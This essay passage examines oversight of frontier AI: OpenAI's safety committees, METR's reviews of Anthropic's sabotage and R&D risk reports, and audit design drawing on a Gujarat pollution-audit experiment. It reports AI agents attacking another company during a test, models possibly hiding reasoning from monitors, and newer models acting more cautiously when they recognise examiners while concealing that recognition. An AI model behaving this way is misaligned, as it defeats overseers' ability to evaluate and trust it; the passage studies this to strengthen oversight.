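The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they said "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The committee has the final say over the release of new models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware had made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure. Sidelining this committee would therefore be harder for OpenAI than dissolving its advisory council was for Google.

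Power over releases was of little use here, though, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and the model did the damage during a test. To prevent such an attack, a committee would need authority over internal experiments, including the power to stop one when an alarm goes off. 凤凰网 also reported that, as of 10 September, Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents.

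Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee that month. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, said in the foundation's announcement that Christiano would strengthen its oversight. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

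The Safety Advisory Group is closer to management. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, the group reviews evidence about a model's dangers and recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership decides. The letter doesn't cover what the Mission Advisory Council may decide, or whether any of the three bodies can review a dismissal.

OpenAI itself gave the public answers that NPR and ABC News reported on 9 October. It defended the dismissals and said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

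## Anthropic's risk reports and the outside reviews of them

OpenAI brought in METR after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses METR for the more routine task of reviewing the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. METR published at least five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. They offer a rare chance to compare a company's judgment of its own models with that of outsiders who saw much of the same evidence.

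### Who judges Claude inside Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and describes what the company will do as its models approach them. Employees write the risk reports, and other employees may then criticise them. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run with four authors. Anthropic published it with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Readers therefore know who the reviewers were and what they thought, whereas Timnit Gebru never learned who at Google had objected to her paper.

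Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model had reached a threshold. Two of Anthropic's co-founders, Dario Amodei and Sam McCandlish, hold those jobs, and few people at the company have more to lose from an adverse decision.

Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. According to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), it had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons since the previous report, along with how it reviews and redacts the reports. A company learns things that justify such changes, but an outsider has to check which version of a threshold a ruling applies.

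The August report makes its case on misalignment (models acting on goals their developer didn't intend) in numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. Critics can therefore say exactly which claim they reject. The report also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Claude's criticisms could be useful because people can check them, but its approval is weak evidence when the question is whether Claude models are hiding something.

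Some of the report's contents hurt Anthropic. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had not run its bioweapon filters on chats with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. These admissions are believable for the same reason as OpenAI's admission that its staff let a test continue after an alarm.

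### The first review and a wrong answer

The pilot report argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It based its conclusion mainly on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

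METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic had given METR unredacted drafts of the report and a draft of the internal review, and had answered questions in writing and in calls. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on, for example that Anthropic had not trained the model to do badly on purpose at certain tasks. It then got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to look for contradictions. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one such employee, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

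Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on Claude to make its written reasoning look innocent. Claude writes out its reasoning before answering, and people and automated monitors check that text for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes suspicious-looking reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking text whatever it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

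This was most likely an honest mistake, since Anthropic found the evidence and reported it. But the first answer favoured Anthropic's case, and the company looked more closely only because an outsider asked.

METR still disagreed on one point when it published its review. It thought Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing out its reasoning, in which case reviewers couldn't detect it by reading the text. METR considered this unlikely and not very dangerous in a model this limited.

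An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. The totals fell partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. The revisions gave readers a better risk report but less evidence about Anthropic's internal checking, because readers never saw the draft before it was corrected. METR addressed this problem in 2026 by publishing separate reviews of the original and revised versions.

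Anthropic checked METR's text before publication because the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, but it made no changes. METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions to the risk report and found them small and reasonable. It considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the company had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some detail about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed and said it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4. METR couldn't verify that estimate directly.

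### A conclusion that the evidence didn't support

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the second. METR recorded that, for the February version, Anthropic had shared its draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again judged the risk low, according to an automated summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur. One of its main worries, which it had also raised about Opus 4, was that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual.

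METR's next review was much more critical. In the automated research and development (R&D) section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In May, METR (2026) concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

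A small group of researchers can answer unanimously even when many others in the company would disagree. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could do their job, and none says yes. With 95% confidence, the share of all its researchers who would say yes is below about 14%. If it asks only ten and none says yes, the limit rises to about 26%.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake was small, but it made the company's case look stronger. Anyone with the raw answers could have caught it, yet it got through Anthropic's checks and into the published report.

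METR also objected to the logic of the argument. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research. But well before full automation, a model that makes human researchers much faster could also bring dangerous abilities sooner than anyone is ready for them.

METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its report did not contain enough evidence to convince outsiders.

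METR wrote a second review that took into account Anthropic's planned changes to the report. The summary of that review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR also had access to Anthropic's internal review, but it didn't assess whether the company was right to leave evidence out of the public report. It advised readers to rely on its original review, which judged the report as METR had first received it.

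### Six outsiders with company laptops

Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Anthropic made a similar pledge in an agreement with the White House. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work under these terms. The company said it wanted to be accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help criminals or competitors.

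EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace in its offices. They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic gave up its publication veto under the new terms. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. Its examples are customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' design, as quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

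The last right discourages unreasonable cuts, because METR can tell the public if Anthropic removes something embarrassing on a weak excuse.

A review published five days later followed the older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but didn't alter its conclusions.

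Even an unused veto makes a published review less informative, because readers can't tell whether the company blocked a harsher one. Anthropic had let METR publish a critical review in May, which is some reassurance. Giving up the veto is better, because readers then don't have to guess how the company would use it.

### A threshold of two

On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, and a much longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. In the review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

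In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the threshold in the version of the policy that took effect in July has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the speedup comes from AI doing the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

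Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding test because capabilities depend on computing power as well as better methods. Cotra estimates that if computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. In a simple model where experiments and researchers' work matter equally for finding better methods, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' work, so they would have to do four to nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's final estimate, which is very uncertain, is about ten times as much work.

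The two parts of METR's finding are compatible. An early warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger arrives, so a model can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low. But if the company is slow to admit that its model has crossed the threshold, everyone else has less time to prepare.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company suspected this was, if anything, an overestimate, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

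According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR is surely right, because if 1.97 is the best estimate and its standard error is 14% (an invented figure), the chance that the true value exceeds two is about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which is a reason to lower that chance but doesn't justify leaving out the doubt.

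Confidentiality is a poor reason for the different wording, because a competitor would learn almost nothing useful from the private version's "roughly two" that it couldn't learn from the public version's "not yet by a factor of 2". The public wording did put Anthropic on the safe side of its own threshold. There is no evidence that anyone chose it for that reason, and a writer who sincerely believed the figure was below two might have used the same words. Still, only an outside reader of the private version was likely to tell the public about the difference.

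### How sure was METR about the doubling?

METR's longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the situation three months later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, computing power and staffing.

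The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate before then.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
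| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using hidden evidence too | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

Brinsa adds that members of METR's team disagreed about the overall judgment, and that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

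Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's figure of ten. But they voted with emoji on Slack, and METR, which had criticized Anthropic's survey in May, treated the result as very loose evidence.

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That conclusion goes further than METR's measurements support. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. If Anthropic progressed slowly in that period, as METR thought possible, twice that rate might still be less than twice the company's fastest earlier rate. In the filing that American companies make before selling shares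 to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

It is unclear which answer Anthropic would prefer. Crossing the threshold invites calls to slow down, but investors may welcome news that a company's products are improving twice as fast. A finding of rapid progress is therefore less clearly against Anthropic's interest than the May finding that the company had argued its case badly.

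### The evidence that readers didn't get

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, other key measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed the important ones in a table to show readers what kinds of evidence it had seen. Such extensive redaction was a big change from METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. There, METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text.

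Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR reported this reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." McCandlish wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible, and it is partly about safety, because helping competitors go faster could make the race more dangerous. But the same reason will apply whenever someone asks whether a company has found a faster way to improve its models. The best evidence will often contain clues about the method, and the case for hiding it gets stronger as the discovery gets more important.

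The right to redact was also much wider than the one Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. It covered any non-public information, perhaps because METR had started the project in August, before the new terms. The next report under the October terms will be a better test of whether the "narrow" categories for redaction are narrow in practice. They will have proved too wide for that description if estimates of algorithmic progress are missing from that report too.

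Midway through, Anthropic also limited the inquiry by dropping a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this, so there was no adverse finding to suppress. But outsiders would like to know how a company that advertises its concern for safety uses its main resource, and they still have to rely on Anthropic's own account.

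Readers can partly judge the redacted evidence by how the people who saw it reacted. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the redacted evidence was probably strong, since it changed the team's mind. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the rest.

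### Is METR independent enough to be taken at its word?

When a reviewer publishes its evidence, readers can check the argument and partly correct for the reviewer's biases. METR's own incentives matter much more here because readers can't see most of the best evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, co-wrote the pilot risk report and is married to Anthropic's president.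 METR has only about 35 employees to examine several companies, any of which can withdraw its access.

METR's November report disclosed another conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

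Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That rule would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but not most of those Gyges describes. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The two are alike in providing desks and laptops, but a bank can't remove its examiner for asking awkward questions.

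These ties would mostly push METR towards leniency, so they give more reason to doubt its reassurances than its criticisms. If METR wanted only to please Anthropic, it probably wouldn't have published the miscounted survey answer or the difference between the public and private versions of the August report. Gyges shows why METR can't serve as a regulator, but METR's reviews are still useful evidence.

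METR's agreement with Anthropic is harder to interpret. In its reviews from October 2025 and March, May and November 2026, METR found faults in Anthropic's reasoning or wording but accepted that the risk was low. The risk may well have been low each time, but a reviewer that was too generous about the conclusion would have produced the same record. Similarly, a Texas hospital ethics committee's high rate of agreement with doctors couldn't show whether the committee was fair.

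A second evaluator could help if it received the same private evidence and wrote its conclusion before seeing METR's. Research review committees often disagree about the same application, so agreement between two separate teams would be stronger evidence than one team's confidence. The second team would also need different funders and friends from METR's, or it might miss the same problems.

Publishing the redacted evidence later would also help. A measurement of algorithmic progress that is valuable to a competitor today may be out of date in a year or two. Anthropic could deposit the evidence with a third party, so that nobody could alter it, and agree to release it on a fixed date unless METR confirmed that it was still sensitive. Readers could then check whether the evidence had supported METR's judgment, and decide how far to trust METR the next time it judged evidence they couldn't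 see.

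## Private auditors: who should choose and pay them

Anthropic chose METR to review its risk reports, and it can choose someone else next time. METR refuses fees, but AI companies pay for some outside evaluations. A reviewer who depends on the company for future work has much the same conflict of interest as an employee. The best evidence of how much harm this conflict does, and how to fix it, comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

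### How factories bought clean reports

From 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The state's High Court, which set up the system, added safeguards: audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

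These safeguards largely failed. Plants and auditors told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors who charged so little were presumably inventing many of their readings. The regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

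The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 plants that needed these audits in two industrial regions. They picked about half the plants at random and changed four things there for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
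3. Engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The colleges weren't allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they had no business to win.
4. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual system, where the auditors had no warning that this might happen.

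| Readings near the end of the experiment | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors reported as legal | 85% | 67% |
| Readings for all pollutants that the colleges found to be legal | 56% | 62% |

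The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It also made an auditor's word worth much more to an outsider. If the colleges' readings are the truth, an outsider under the usual system starts with a 56% probability that a reading is legal, and an auditor's report that it is legal raises this to 66% at most. Under the new system, the same report raises the probability from 62% to as much as 92%. (These are upper limits because they assume that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal.)

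Better auditors don't explain the difference. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each firm with itself across the two years and found it 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution accurately, and did so more often when they had a financial reason to.

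Plants under the new system also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations below that of plants under the usual system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

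### Why no single change gets the credit

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think each change depends on the others. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Auditors who weren't randomly assigned could still win business by being known as lenient. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, an honest auditor loses money on every visit.

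The evidence for the accuracy bonus is weaker. Auditors' pollution readings at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began at the start of the second year. The researchers didn't randomise this change, so something else could have caused the jump, but the timing suggests that the bonus helped. An AI company that adopts only one part of the system, for example by paying through an independent fund while still picking the evaluator, can't cite Gujarat as proof that this works.

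### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. Gujarat had numerical pollution limits, and a second laboratory could measure the same chimney within days. No second measurement can check an estimate of the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. But another team can repeat some of an AI evaluator's work, such as running a hacking test or counting the answers to a staff survey, and the experiment is a good guide for that work. It is a much weaker guide to getting honest forecasts, or honest judgments about whether a model has hidden goals.

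Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off. Without the threat of such penalties, more accurate audits might not have reduced pollution. The new system also had enough auditors, since more firms wanted to join than it needed.

The failure of Gujarat's original safeguards is more directly relevant. The state required certification, limited repeat business and threatened to strike auditors off, but auditors still misreported on a large scale. AI companies and policymakers should therefore be wary of any plan that relies on such rules but lets the company choose and pay its auditor.

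### A plan for auditing frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan so far. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. The plan covers companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could gain business if companies adopted the plan.

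Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead, because the company's most dangerous system may be one the audit did not cover. For example, an unreleased research model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

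The plan grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor may examine | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system and a little internal information | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Internal documents, samples of logs, and staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
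| 3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with inspections at short notice | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be practical by mid-year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027, but only with heavy investment.

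The access rules are meant to satisfy both auditors and companies. Auditors might work on company premises or on monitored laptops, and only some members of a team might see the most sensitive material. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. That rule would have helped in the disputes over unpublished research, where OpenAI and Anthropic lost little by keeping their records closed.

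Under the plan, lead auditors couldn't own shares in the company, and their payment couldn't depend on the audit's result. They would need deep expertise in AI safety and security. They could hire specialists for subjects such as biological weapons, but would be responsible for the whole report. The plan also includes public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contracts so that a company can't shop around for easier terms.

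These rules resemble Gujarat's original safeguards more than its successful reforms. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor may still expect future work to depend on favourable findings. But they require payment from someone other than the company only at the third level. At the first two levels, the only ones they recommend for now, the company may pay an auditor who also has to take much of what it says on trust. Independent payment matters most at those two levels, because an auditor with little evidence has the most room to be generous.

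### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues listed other possible sources of money: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes industries and a levy on AI companies. They didn't pick one, because there was little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

Insurers look like good candidates to choose and pay auditors because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But some are already excluding harm caused by AI from their policies, and an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, so it has little reason to pay for research into a disaster far larger than that. Business customers want to know whether a model is reliable, but they may care less about how it could hurt other people. If the industry runs the levy, no single company can punish an auditor by withholding a fee, but the companies still control the money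 as a group.

A pool run by a regulator is closest to the Gujarat reform. For it to work the same way, the regulator would also have to assign the auditor, pay enough for a thorough job and hire a second team to repeat some of the work. The company would have to let the assigned auditor in, because a central pool is not much use if a company can turn away evaluators until it gets one it likes.

### When the company disputes a finding

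Under the plan, a company can correct factual errors in a draft, supply missing context and respond to provisional conclusions. The auditor records these objections and, where appropriate, includes them in the final report. If the two sides still disagree, they go to arbitration, which shouldn't delay the rest of the audit. Arbitrators could also settle disputes over redactions. The company's board receives the full report, but the public may get only a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

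This is a sensible appeal process for the company, but an employee or user whose complaint prompted the audit has no right to challenge a report that clears the company. American research review boards have the same imbalance. Arbitration could also create a new conflict of interest if the company helped to choose and pay the arbitrator.

### What the companies have promised

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, policies that describe how they identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best commitments from all twelve on each criterion would have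 scored 54%.

Oversight was a common weakness. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, in which employees check whether the safety work is done as promised but don't run it themselves. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

The scores measure only what companies had put in writing. A company may have a good audit department that its framework doesn't mention, or a good policy that its staff ignore. The researchers also checked only whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. Their criteria came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also worked on this comparison, and different criteria would have given different percentages. So 18% doesn't mean that the typical company does 18% of what safety requires. The 54% is more informative, because it shows that companies could promise far more just by adopting commitments that at least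 one competitor had already made.

The low scores also limit what an auditor can do. Suppose a framework requires five tests and an executive's signature before a release. An auditor can confirm that staff ran the tests and the executive signed, but the model could still be dangerous if the tests were too easy. To find that out, the auditor has to judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't support its conclusion.

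Checking the procedure is easier, but only when the company has promised something definite. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Commitments worded this way are hard to break, so if auditors check only whether companies follow their own frameworks, the companies with the vaguest frameworks will pass most easily.

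### Promises since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-level access. Amodei wanted the evaluators to verify that companies were slowing down development. METR has since started work inside Anthropic, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under an agreement with the White House and didn't mention Altman's pledge. It describes them as a first phase, so fuller access may follow. Using four evaluators makes OpenAI less dependent on one organisation's judgment, but they can check each other only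 if at least two examine the same evidence.

In September, OpenAI also proposed a system for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that this system is voluntary too. All these promises improve access, which was a serious problem, but the company still chooses the evaluator.

### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Demand for auditors could soon grow much faster than supply. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries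 want to make AI audits mandatory.

The shortage also makes independence harder. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees usually raises doubts about the auditor's independence. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven of them to keep each below 15%. If the twelve companies with safety frameworks each hired one auditor, they could support only one such firm. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, and suggest that auditors could also earn money from other work.

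They would enlarge the pool of auditors by training academics, bringing in accounting and security firms, and letting recent AI company employees do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead auditor. This is a good plan for the next few years, but it wouldn't help with an audit that has to start next month. Until there are more auditors, a random draw among two or three qualified teams would protect less than it did in Gujarat, but it would still make it harder for a company to reward leniency.

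### Tests that may miss the danger

METR's Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies make few standardised claims an auditor could verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on tests of a model's values, but it's hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to pass them. Her argument carries extra weight because METR benefits from demand for evaluators.

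A model may also behave differently when it recognises its examiner. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user seemed to be. The models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI companies. The average effects were small, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Similarly, Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day.

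Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that this won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so an auditor needs to sample ordinary use and run tests designed to provoke rare behaviour.

The best reply to Cotra is that auditors can already catch arithmetic errors, missing tests and conclusions that go beyond the evidence, even before the science is complete. But they should say plainly when they have checked only those things. Certifying a model as "safe" would go far beyond what today's methods can establish. Publishing the evidence, Cotra's preferred remedy, would let other researchers find better methods.

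### Secrets, friendship and goodwill

An auditor with deep access could leak a model or a training method, or carry ideas from one client to another. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict contracts. Software that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests may also help, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have so far tried it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

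These precautions protect the company more than the public. Anthropic kept a right to redact, although Amodei said it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would still be "a political and commercial question". Who decides what counts as proprietary therefore matters as much as the written rule.

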